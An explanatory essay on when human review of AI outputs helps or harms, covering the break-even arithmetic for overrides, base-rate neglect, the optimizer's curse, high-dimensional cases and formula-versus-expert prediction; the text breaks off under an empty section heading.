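# Overseeing AI in domains where human intuition is unreliable

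## What an overseer does, and when review helps or harms

An overseer is a person whose job is to catch and correct an AI system's errors, one case at a time or in aggregate. An override is an overseer's decision to replace the system's output with their own. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that an organization has to assign to particular people, and measures its success by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

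Oversight is hardest where AI is most useful. Without help, people do badly at statistical prediction, optimization (finding the best of a vast number of possible plans) and problems in which many variables act at once. Organizations therefore adopt AI for these problems, but then ask people to check the results.

Hurricane forecasting is a current example. The US National Hurricane Center began using an AI model from Google DeepMind in its official forecasts in 2025 (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). By September 2026, the model's storm tracks were more accurate than the Center's own for the second season running, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The hurricane specialist James Franklin, quoted by Michigan Public (2025), said such models find patterns in historical records that "a person could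 not extract on their own". Human forecasters still decide the official forecast. To change the model's predicted track, they need a reason to think the model is wrong in that case, and they cannot get one by redoing its calculations in their heads.

Lisanne Bainbridge described the same bind in process plants and on flight decks in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then tells the operator to make sure it is working. If the computer considers more dimensions than the operator can, faster and by more exact criteria, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was too weak to make those decisions, it is unclear how the operator could tell. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been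 given an impossible task". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) finds the same irony in AI, where people end up overseeing systems meant to overcome their own imperfections.

"Impossible" is too strong as a general verdict, because an overseer may have private information about a case that the system lacks. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The physician may know that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse one. Whether such knowledge makes review worthwhile depends on the overseer's job and how often the overseer is wrong.

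### Four jobs

"Human in the loop" can mean several kinds of work, and people arguing about oversight often misunderstand each other because they have different kinds in mind.

An overseer may have to approve each decision before it takes effect, like a radiologist who signs every report that an AI tool drafts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this as the strongest and slowest form of control, and one that turns into rubber-stamping as the number of decisions grows.

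Other overseers review only flagged cases. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes social media moderators who have seconds to judge each post that software flags as possibly harmful. The system handles everything else alone, so an error that raises no flag never reaches a moderator. Supervisors who can step in on exceptions are in a similar position. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines such a process as one that produces decisions by default without the human, who can only prevent, modify or override them. If the supervisor does nothing, every decision goes through, whereas work that needs a person's approval would stop.

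A person can also watch aggregate results, such as error rates by month, differences between groups of people, and signs that a model is getting worse as the world changes. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from correcting single outputs in real time. The remedy is to retrain, restrict or withdraw the system. The overseer does not need to be able to judge any single output, as long as somebody records how the cases turned out. However, the overseer can see harm to individuals only after it has happened.

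The last of the four jobs is to give the feedback used to train a model. People label data or rate answers, and training pushes the model towards what they approved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) includes this work among the meanings of the phrase, and warns of a loop in which poor oversight feeds back into training. An approver who rejects a right answer affects one case, but a rater who keeps doing so teaches the model to answer similar questions wrongly. Much of the research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways for weaker judges to supervise more capable AI systems, addresses this job.

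### Two errors

An overseer who judges individual outputs can let a wrong one pass or overturn a right one. Sterz and colleagues attribute missed errors to excessive reliance on the system, and mistaken reversals to too little trust in it or too much confidence in one's own judgment.

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without giving contrary evidence due weight, which leaves errors uncorrected. Algorithm aversion is preferring human judgement to an algorithm that is known or shown to be more accurate. It leads an overseer to override too readily and replace correct outputs with wrong ones.

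Proposals for human review usually focus on the errors it will catch, as does some formal work. In the model of paid reviewers in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), the final output is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer fails to notice. Review in that model can waste money but can't make the output worse, because the reviewer never changes a correct answer. Real reviewers sometimes change correct answers, and whether review helps depends on how often they do.

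### The break-even rule

Take a system whose outputs are either right or wrong, and an overseer who sees all of them. Three quantities settle the matter:

- *e* is the AI's error rate;
- *d* is the share of the AI's errors that the overseer catches and corrects;
- *f* is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overturns.

Before review, accuracy is 1 − *e*. Review adds the corrected errors, which make up *e·d* of all cases, and takes away the spoiled successes, which make up (1 − *e*)·*f*. Accuracy after review is therefore

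1 − *e* + *e·d* − (1 − *e*)·*f*,

and review raises accuracy only if

*e·d* > (1 − *e*)·*f*.

This identity is arithmetic and assumes nothing about how people think. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) derive the same identity for AI models that revise AI answers, and the algebra does not depend on who revises the answers.

A reviewer who seems good can still lower accuracy. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and the overseer catches half of its errors and wrongly overturns 3% of its correct outputs. In 10,000 cases, the overseer fixes 250 of the AI's 500 errors but overturns 285 of its 9,500 correct outputs, so accuracy falls from 95% to 94.65%.

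Review can lower accuracy because an accurate system produces far more correct outputs than wrong ones. At 95% accuracy there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so raising *f* by one percentage point cancels the benefit of raising *d* by 19. At 99% the ratio is 99 to 1, and an overseer who catches half the errors must keep *f* below about 0.5% to improve accuracy. At this level, even an overseer who caught every error would lower accuracy by overturning slightly more than 1% of correct outputs. The table shows how one reviewer affects accuracy as the system improves, with *d* fixed at 50% and *f* at 3%.

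| AI error rate | Accuracy before review | Accuracy after review | Highest *f* that breaks even when *d* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 87.60% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 92.30% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 95% | 94.65% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 99% | 96.53% | 0.5% |

Once the model's error rate falls below about 5.7%, the same reviewer does more harm than good. An organization that tested its review step on last year's model and found it useful may therefore be wrong to keep it for this year's.

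Almost any review helps when a system is bad enough. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS that accused people of fraud with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues cite a later audit that found a 93% error rate. A reviewer who caught only 8% of the false accusations would have improved accuracy even if they also threw out every true one.

The rule is simpler when outputs are yes-or-no, because every override then either corrects an error or introduces one. Review raises accuracy when more than half of the overrides are right. In the example above, the overseer was right in 250 of 535 overrides, or 47%. To calculate that figure, an organization has to record both the system's original output and the overseer's, and find out the correct answer in each case. Reitich points out that comparing accuracy before and after review is not enough. A net loss of 35 cases could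 come from 250 corrections and 285 mistakes, or from no corrections and 35 mistakes, and these call for different remedies.

Nor are *d* and *f* fixed traits of a person. An overseer who becomes more suspicious raises both. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats checking as a problem in signal detection, the theory of how observers pick out a signal from noise. The theory separates how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones, which it calls sensitivity, from how much evidence they demand before acting. Sensitivity is

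Φ⁻¹(*d*) − Φ⁻¹(*f*),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the reviewer in the table it is 1.88. If both kinds of error cost the same, the best policy is to override only when the evidence is at least (1 − *e*)/*e* times as likely to arise from a wrong output as from a right one. At a 5% error rate that means 19 times.

In the textbook version of the model, with two bell curves of equal width, the same reviewer following this policy would catch about 27% of the errors and overturn only 0.6% of the correct outputs, raising accuracy to 95.75%. So the reviewer in the example could tell errors from correct outputs well enough to help, but did harm by acting on too little evidence. At a 1% error rate, the required ratio is 99, and the reviewer should let more than nine in ten errors through. Following the policy would then produce about three extra correct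 cases in 10,000. Whether people show such restraint has to be judged from the field evidence on overrides.

There are also reasons to expect *d* to fall as systems improve. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. In face recognition, *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that the share of false matches reviewers caught was less than half as large at the strictest setting as at looser ones. A 2025 model by Bastani and Cachon, summarized in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, also showed that under certain payment schemes the cost of keeping reviewers attentive can grow rapidly as AI accuracy improves. The table holds *d* at 50%, so it may overstate how well review works for the best systems.

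Which cases an overseer reviews matters as much as the overseer's skill. Suppose the system with the 5% error rate can flag the tenth of its cases where its confidence is lowest, and 30% of those are wrong. The reviewer, with *d* and *f* as before, now looks at 1,000 of every 10,000 cases, fixes 150 of the 300 errors and spoils 21 of the 700 correct outputs. Overall accuracy rises from 95% to 96.29%, whereas reviewing every case would have lowered it. The gain depends on the flags being informative and on the reviewer doing as well on the flagged cases as on the rest. The second condition is doubtful if the system's confidence is low because the cases are hard.

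### Average accuracy and rare disasters

The break-even rule counts all errors equally, but in most settings where people insist on oversight, some errors are worse than others. Zhang accounts for this by weighting harm relative to recovery. In the notation above, if a missed error is *k* times as bad as a wrongly overturned output, review is worthwhile when *k·e·d* exceeds (1 − *e*)·*f*, leaving aside the reviewer's wages. For the reviewer who lowered accuracy from 95% to 94.65%, review is worthwhile if *k* is above 1.14.

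Larger differences in harm can justify review that sharply lowers accuracy. Suppose a missed error does 19 times as much harm as a needless override, and the AI is wrong in 5% of cases. The rarity of errors then offsets their greater harm, so the overseer should override whenever the evidence points even slightly towards an error. The reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.88 would catch 83% of the errors and overturn 17% of the correct outputs. Accuracy would drop from 95% to about 83%, but the total harm from missed errors and needless overrides would fall by about two thirds. Conversely, where overturning a correct output is the more harmful mistake, as when a doctor dismisses a true alarm about a brain bleed, the break-even rule makes review look better than it is.

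Errors of the same type can also differ in severity. Suppose 5 of the AI's 500 errors would be disasters, and the overseer catches 4 of them among its 250 catches. The overseer also fixes 246 ordinary errors but makes 285 new errors. If none of the new errors is a disaster, review prevents 4 disasters and adds 39 ordinary errors, so the overseer is still worth having if a disaster is at least as bad as ten ordinary errors.

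Much of the case for oversight rests on this kind of protection. Sterz and colleagues take reducing risk, not improving average accuracy, as its main aim. So does the EU's AI Act. Its Article 14, quoted by Langer, Lazar and Baum, directs oversight of high-risk systems to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". Crootof and colleagues distinguish a corrective role, in which a person is meant to make the system's decisions more accurate, from a resilience role, in which the person is a backstop for when the system breaks down. A pilot who takes over from a failing autopilot is a backstop, and we would not judge the pilot by whether they fly more smoothly than the autopilot on an ordinary day.

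The argument is sound but easy to abuse, because a claim to prevent rare disasters is hard to test. If a disaster comes once in 100,000 cases, a trial of 10,000 cases has about a 90% chance of containing none. A trial without a disaster can measure the overseer's everyday mistakes well, but it can't measure the supposed benefit. An organization that keeps a reviewer to prevent disasters therefore needs a separate reason to believe the reviewer would recognize one. Bainbridge thought sudden, complete breakdowns were relatively easy to spot. She worried more about gradual ones, because automatic control compensates for a developing fault and can hide the trend from the operator until it can no longer be controlled.

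## Why intuition fails in statistics, optimization and many dimensions

Whether review helps depends on how well an overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Someone who can't redo the AI's work has to go by whether the answer looks right. That is good enough in much of life, but in statistics, optimization and problems with many variables, it often leads people to mistake a right answer for a wrong one, or the reverse, for reasons that differ by field.

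### Statistics

Psychologists once thought fairly well of people's statistical intuitions. Lejarraga and Hertwig recall a 1967 review of more than 160 experiments, which concluded that probability theory and statistics could be the basis for models of how people draw inferences. Within seven years, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had rejected that conclusion. They argued that people asked how likely something is to belong to a group tend to answer the easier question of how much it resembles a typical member, a shortcut they called representativeness. Resemblance is often informative, but it doesn't depend on how common the group is or how reliable the evidence is.

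In the best-known test, Kahneman and Tversky (1972, *On the Psychology of Prediction*) told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful, conservative man of 45 who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. The average estimate was 50% in the group told there were few engineers and 55% in the group told there were many.

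The gap should have been much wider. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that Jack is an engineer equal the odds before reading his description, multiplied by how much better the description fits engineers than lawyers. The starting odds are 30/70 in one group and 70/30 in the other, and the description multiplies both by the same factor. The final odds should therefore differ by a factor of (7/3)², or about 5.4, whatever the description. If a description makes Jack 50% likely to be an engineer in the group with fewer engineers, it should make him 84% likely to be one in the other group.

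The participants did understand the proportions. When they had no description, they correctly answered 30% and 70%. But when Kahneman and Tversky described a man called Dick in terms chosen to reveal nothing about his profession, the median answer in both groups was 50%. The uninformative description led people to ignore the base rate, which is the share of such cases in the whole group.

When the base rate of harmful outputs is low, most of an automatic monitor's flags can be false alarms. Suppose 1 AI output in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags 95% of the harmful outputs and 2% of the rest. Among 100,000 outputs, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 4.5% of its 2,093 flags are correct. A reviewer who has heard that the monitor is "95% accurate" will probably expect most flags to be correct, and will block many harmless outputs.

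A better catch rate hardly changes this. If the monitor caught every harmful output, the share of flags that are real would rise only to 4.8%. For half of the flags to be real, the developer would have to cut the rate of false flags from 2% to slightly under 0.1%.

The share of false flags can also vary widely within one tool. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems that look for errors in scientific papers, and had a panel judge the flags they raised on clean copies. For the leading systems, the panel judged 3% of flags about general issues to be false, compared with 30% of flags about mathematics in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers. An editor who trusted such a tool because it was reliable on general issues would trust its mathematics flags far too much, and those are probably also the hardest for the editor to check.

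People also pay too little attention to sample size. In *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) told undergraduates about a town with two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. They asked which hospital would have more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies born were boys. Most students answered that the numbers would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the two hospitals. If boys and girls are equally likely, the smaller hospital can expect about 55 such days and the larger one about 25, because the proportion of boys varies more in small samples.

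Training does not reliably cure the neglect of sample size. Tversky and Kahneman found that experienced research psychologists also put too much faith in small samples. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), which Kahneman wrote with the psychologist Gary Klein, reports that the people studied included two who had written statistics textbooks. Trained people don't always ignore sample size, though. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, people with doctorates rated their confidence in findings at 70 out of 100 on average when samples were large and 43 when they were small. Yet sample size made no difference to their judgements of guilt.

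An overseer runs into this problem when deciding how far to trust a new system. Suppose they check 20 outputs and find no mistakes. A system that is wrong 10% of the time would pass that test about one time in eight, since 0.9²⁰ is 0.12. To be reasonably sure that the error rate is below 1%, the overseer would need about 300 correct outputs in a row. (By "reasonably sure" I mean the usual standard, under which a system with a 1% error rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing.)

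Intuition also tends to neglect regression to the mean. An extreme result is usually due in part to luck, so the next result tends to be closer to the average. Kahneman and Tversky asked 108 graduate students in psychology about a randomly chosen person who scores 140 on an IQ test, where the score is the true IQ plus a random error. The students gave a high estimate that they were 95% sure the true IQ was below, and a low estimate that they were 95% sure it was above. The midpoint of this range should be below 140, because someone with so high a score is more likely to have had good luck than bad. If 90% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people, the best estimate is 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 136. But 73 of the students centred their range on 140, and only 24 centred it lower.

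People who notice regression to the mean tend to invent a cause for it. Instructors at a flight school told psychologists that praise made pilots worse, because pilots praised for an excellent manoeuvre usually did less well on the next one. Excellent manoeuvres are partly luck, so this would have happened without the praise. When Kahneman and Tversky put the story to graduate students, none mentioned regression. Similarly, if a team adjusts its AI system after an unusually bad month, the next month will probably be better even if the adjustment did nothing, and the team will believe that it worked.

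### Optimization

Suppose a van can carry 100 kilograms, and the aim is to load as much weight as possible from four parcels of 60, 50, 50 and 30 kilograms. A sensible person starts with the largest parcel, adds whatever still fits, and ends up with 60 + 30 = 90 kilograms. The best plan is to take the two 50-kilogram parcels, which add up to exactly 100. But to a supervisor walking past, leaving the largest parcel behind looks like a mistake, so the worse plan seems better.

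A supervisor can do the arithmetic for four parcels, but 50 parcels allow more than a thousand trillion possible selections, so the supervisor can judge the plan only by how it looks.

In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) showed 73 people pairs of optimal packings and asked which was easier to understand. People tended to choose packings that were close to what the largest-first rule would produce, had simple contents in each bin, and were displayed in order of size. When one packing departed from the largest-first rule by one standard deviation more than the other, the odds that people would choose it fell by 27%.

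This is indirect evidence about overseers, because participants weren't asked which packing was better. The three properties also explained only about 8% of the variation in people's choices. Still, if equally good plans can differ in how sensible they look, appearance can't be a reliable guide to quality. Pegler and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people had trouble picking the best solution from a set of varying quality.

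People do surprisingly well at one kind of optimization, the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For 24 cities there are more than 10²² possible trips. In *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 20.8 million routes from 1,107 people who played the problem as a game. The players had two seconds per city and received no feedback on length. Compared with the shortest routes found by an exact solver, theirs were on average 6% longer with 10 cities and 11% longer with 24. With 24 cities, the best routes, each picked from roughly 140 on the same map, were only 0.3% longer than the shortest possible.

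People can probably find short routes between cities on a flat map because they can see the shape of a good route. The shortest route on such a map never crosses itself, and it visits the outermost cities in their order around the edge. *A glass-box interactive machine learning approach for solving NP-hard problems* (2017) describes earlier experiments in which people found better routes than a simple rule of always going to the nearest unvisited city, even though most of their individual moves were to the nearest one.

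This talent may not extend far. A real delivery plan also has to respect time windows, drivers' shifts and the capacity of each van, none of which shows up as distance on a map. The knapsack problem, where people choose items of different weights and values to fit in a bag, has no helpful picture. *Phase transition in the knapsack problem* (2018) reports that people become less likely to find the best selection as the problems become more complex.

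Being good at drawing routes also does not make someone good at checking them. A person whose own routes are typically 11% too long has no basis for objecting to an AI's route that is 5% too long. They can measure any alternative they think of, and a shorter one is a real improvement. If they don't find one, they have learned little unless the solver also supplies a certificate that no shorter route exists.

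Optimization also makes the chosen plan look better than it is. An optimizer picks the option with the highest estimated value, and because estimates contain errors, that option is likely to be one whose value was overestimated. On average, it will turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates were unbiased. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

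The size of the effect is easy to work out when all options are equally good. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. The expected overestimate is then the average of the largest of *n* random draws,

*n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*,

where φ is the height of the bell curve and Φ the share of it that lies below *x*. For three options the result is 0.85 standard deviations. For 100 options it is about 2.5, and for 1,000 it is about 3.2. If an AI compares 100 equally good delivery plans, and its cost estimates are typically off by $10,000, the winner will look about $25,000 cheaper than it turns out to be. A more thorough search makes this worse.

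When the options really differ, the effect is smaller but does not vanish. In one of Smith and Winkler's simulations there are three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, and yet it falls short of its estimate by 0.54 standard deviations on average. (The original paper gave 0.22. A consultant spotted the mistake, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction which showed that the curse was a good deal stronger than they had first reported.)

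So an overseer can go wrong in two ways here. They may take the forecast for the winning plan at face value. Or, after several plans have fallen short, they may decide that the optimizer is choosing badly and start to override it, although it may be making the best choices that the estimates allow. The remedy is to correct the estimates and leave the choosing alone. If the true values of the options have variance τ² around an average *m*, and the estimation errors have variance σ², the best guess for an option with estimate *V* is

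*m* + (*V* − *m*) · τ² / (τ² + σ²).

When the two variances are equal, this halves the distance between the estimate and the average, just as it did for the IQ score of 140. In practice nobody knows τ² beforehand, but hierarchical Bayesian analysis can estimate such quantities from the data. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that both Smith and Winkler and a similar paper from the following year use this method.

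### Many dimensions

People picture a collection of cases as a cloud, with most cases near the middle and a few odd ones at the edge. This picture is roughly right with two or three measurements per case, but wrong with a hundred.

In *n* dimensions, the outermost 1% of a ball's radius contains a fraction 1 − 0.99ⁿ of its volume. That is 2% for a flat disc, 3% for an ordinary ball and 63% for a ball in 100 dimensions. Almost none of the 100-dimensional ball's volume is near the centre, because a point near the centre has to be near it in every direction at once.

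A checklist has the same problem. Suppose that a loan application or a patient's record has 100 independent features, each in its normal range in 95% of cases. Only about 0.6% of cases (0.95¹⁰⁰) will be normal in every feature, and the average case will have five abnormal ones. With only 10 features, about 60% of cases would be entirely normal, so a reviewer trained on short forms will find many apparent oddities in long ones.

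This matters because overseers often justify an override by pointing to something unusual about the case. Some unusual facts are good reasons, as a broken leg is for overriding a prediction that somebody will go to the cinema tonight. But with 100 features, a reviewer who looks for a reason to make an exception will nearly always find one. To limit exceptions to 5% of cases, the reviewer would have to ignore any abnormality that occurs more often than about once in 2,000 cases. On a bell curve, that means setting the threshold at about 3.5 standard deviations from the average instead of the usual two.

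The calculation assumes that the features are independent, but real features rarely are. Height correlates with weight, and income with savings. The more strongly the features correlate, the larger the share of cases that are normal on every feature, up to 95% if all of them move together. Real records fall somewhere in between, so 0.6% is best read as an illustration of how quickly that share shrinks as features are added.

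Comparing a new case with past ones also becomes less reliable as the number of features grows. If two cases have an even chance of matching on each of 20 independent features, they will match on all 20 about once in a million comparisons. Even a doctor who has seen 10,000 patients is unlikely to have seen one who matches the current patient on all 20. When an expert remembers "a case just like this one", the two cases probably match only on the few features the expert noticed.

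More information can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. Suppose two tests each have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome an expert is trying to predict. If the tests are unrelated, the best combination of them has a correlation of 0.71 with the outcome. If the tests have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the combination reaches only 0.53, because the second test mostly repeats the first. Yet Kahneman and Tversky found that people were more confident when the inputs were highly correlated, since such inputs usually agree and form a coherent picture. Most reviewers will think an AI's recommendation is well supported if it cites five indicators, even if all five come from the same bank statement.

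### The case for intuition

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has been the best-known critic of this research. Gigerenzer (1991) disputed its two main products, the list of biases and the explanation of them by shortcuts such as representativeness. He argued in part that the experiments put questions in a form that people handle badly. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, returned to the problem of the engineers and lawyers. They argued that whether people use base rates depends on how they represent the problem to themselves, and that random sampling of the descriptions is crucial. Someone who doubts that the descriptions were randomly sampled has a reason to disregard the proportions.

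Gigerenzer also recommends natural frequencies, which are plain counts of cases. "The monitor flagged 2,093 outputs and 95 of them were harmful" is much easier to understand than a base rate of 0.1%, a catch rate of 95% and a false-flag rate of 2%, though both describe the same monitor. *An indirect debiasing method* cites several studies in which frequencies reduced base-rate neglect. Showing reviewers such counts next to each flag would take little effort.

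Using frequencies does not remove every error. In one famous example, people read a description of a fictional woman, Linda, that suggests she is a feminist. Many judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some of Gigerenzer's allies held that this mistake disappears when people estimate frequencies. Leung, Wong and colleagues repeated an experiment on this question with 1,032 people and still found the error for Linda, though not for a second character called James.

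Gigerenzer also argues that simple rules of thumb work well in the environments they suit. A rule that relies on one good cue and ignores the rest can be quick and accurate if the other cues add little. People's success with routes on a map fits this view. Kahneman and Tversky themselves wrote that such shortcuts are generally quite useful. The remaining dispute is mostly about how often the environment suits them, which for an overseer depends on the job.

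Kahneman and Klein tried to settle when an expert's intuition deserves trust. They came from opposite camps. Kahneman had spent his career on errors of judgement, while Klein had studied experts whose intuition was excellent, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse. Klein's colleagues had also interviewed nurses who could tell that a premature baby had an infection before the blood tests came back positive. To their surprise, Kahneman and Klein agreed on most points. They adopted the view of the psychologist Herbert Simon that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", and concluded that skilled intuition requires

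- a regular environment, in which there are valid cues to what is going on or what will happen next; and
- enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is prompt and clear.

Fires and sick babies give such cues, and the people who deal with them soon find out whether they were right. Share prices and long-term political events don't, and Kahneman and Klein think that no amount of experience makes anyone good at predicting them. In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

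Confidence is no substitute for these conditions. A hunch based on long experience feels the same as one based on a superficial resemblance. Larrick and Feiler (2015) report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time.

### Can a reviewer of AI output acquire skilled intuition?

A reviewer needs cues to the AI's mistakes, which are different from cues to the right answer. An experienced radiologist knows what tumours look like, but may not know which scans a new tool tends to misread. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill fractionated expertise, and believe it is the rule among professionals. Auditors can be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail.

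Some AI systems fail in regular ways. If a tool always misreads images from one old scanner, radiologists will soon learn to distrust it there. But developers can find such patterns too and are likely to fix them first, so the remaining mistakes will tend to have no obvious pattern. An update may also change which mistakes the system makes, leaving part of what reviewers have learned out of date.

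Reviewers also get little practice at spotting failures, because good systems seldom fail. A reviewer who reads 50 outputs a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, will see about one harmful output a month, which is very little to learn from. If the reviewer reads only outputs flagged by the monitor described earlier, about 1 in 22 will be harmful, or about two a day. The reviewer can learn far more from these, provided that somebody tells them which outputs were harmful.

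Reviewers often can't find out whether their decisions were right. A loan officer who overrules the AI and rejects an applicant will never know whether the applicant would have repaid. A moderator who blocks a harmless post sees that no harm followed, and may well count the block as a success. Like the physician with the typhoid patients, these reviewers can grow more confident without their judgement improving. When the AI's advice concerns the distant future, as with a pension plan, the outcome is known decades too late for anyone to learn from it.

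Reviewers are more likely to improve where they learn the outcome quickly, whatever they decided. A programmer who reviews AI-written code can run the tests within minutes, and a forecaster who adjusts a forecast of tomorrow's temperature will know tomorrow whether the adjustment helped. Elsewhere, an organization can create some of the missing feedback by planting known errors among the outputs and telling reviewers straight away which ones they missed. But reviewers learn to recognize planted errors, which may look quite different from the AI's own.

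## Why formulas beat experts at combining evidence

Psychologists were testing expert intuition against simple formulas long before anyone asked people to check an AI. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked which of two methods is right more often when making predictions from evidence already collected about a person, such as test scores, interview notes and a criminal record. In clinical prediction, an expert combines the evidence in their head, perhaps after discussing it with colleagues. In mechanical prediction, a fixed rule combines it, such as an equation, a table or a simple count of good and bad signs.

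The question is how to combine evidence, not what kind to use. A psychiatrist can interpret test scores by intuition, and a formula can include a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn.

For a fair comparison, the expert and the formula must predict the same cases from the same information, and researchers must know how the cases turned out. The earliest study did not meet this standard. In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess published the outcomes of 3,000 paroles in Illinois. For each prisoner, he counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting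 success and much worse at predicting failure. But they left many cases undecided, probably the hard ones, so even their slight advantage in predicting success is doubtful.

In a 1989 review in *Science*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl wrote that researchers must test a formula on cases they did not use to build it. A formula fitted to past cases also fits some of the chance patterns in them, so it looks more accurate on those cases than it will be on new ones.

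In a 1943 study, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from two numbers, an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both numbers, as well as notes from an earlier interview, further aptitude and achievement tests, scores for personality and vocational interests, and an eight-page form on matters such as hobbies and whether the student had a quiet place to study. They then interviewed each student themselves.

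*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) gives the results as correlations, where 0 means that predictions are useless and 1 that they line up perfectly with outcomes. The equation scored 0.70 for the 89 women and 0.45 for the 73 men, while the counsellors scored 0.69 and 0.35. The counsellors did no better than the equation even though they also had an interview and extra paperwork to draw on.

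### The record since 1954

Meehl found about 20 such comparisons. He scored one as a win for the experts, but it turned out to contain a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. In all the others, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

The largest review since then is Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. It covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour, with predictions ranging from diagnoses and parole violations to business failures and football results. In most of the studies the experts had more information than the formula, and in none did they have less. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal.

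People often quote an earlier tally of the same 136 studies, in which Grove and Meehl counted 64 wins for the formula, 64 ties and 8 wins for the experts. A lead counted as a win only if it was at least as large as 60% correct against 50%. The tally matches the ends of the later ranges that are most favorable to formulas. At the least favorable ends, formulas win in 33% of studies and experts in 16%, so formulas still win twice as often.

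When formulas and experts are equally accurate, formulas are still preferable because they are cheaper. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

Grove and Meehl report that neither experience nor years of training made a real difference to how well experts did against formulas. Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse, relative to formulas, when the evidence included an interview.

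Kuncel and colleagues asked the same question about hiring and university admissions, using 25 samples from 17 studies. The experts knew the jobs and organizations involved, and often had information that the formula lacked. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with what happened later.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
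| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 0.47 | 0.46 |

These figures assume that an employer has enough data to set the formula's weights well. Under the strictest correction for weights that fit chance patterns in the data, the formulas only matched the experts on two of the five outcomes. The formulas' advantage in predicting job performance is large enough to matter in practice. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that when an employer who hires 30% of applicants has experts combine the evidence instead of a formula, it loses about a quarter of the improvement in hiring that the selection process could bring.

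*Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies containing 45,673 judgements of how likely people were to offend. Total scores from risk assessment tools predicted offending better than professionals' unstructured judgement did.

A formula can beat an expert and still be inaccurate. Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta analyses reveal* reports that only 41% of people rated high risk by violence prediction tools went on to commit a violent offence. The tools were much better at identifying people who were safe, as 91% of those rated low risk did not commit one.

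### Where experts lose accuracy

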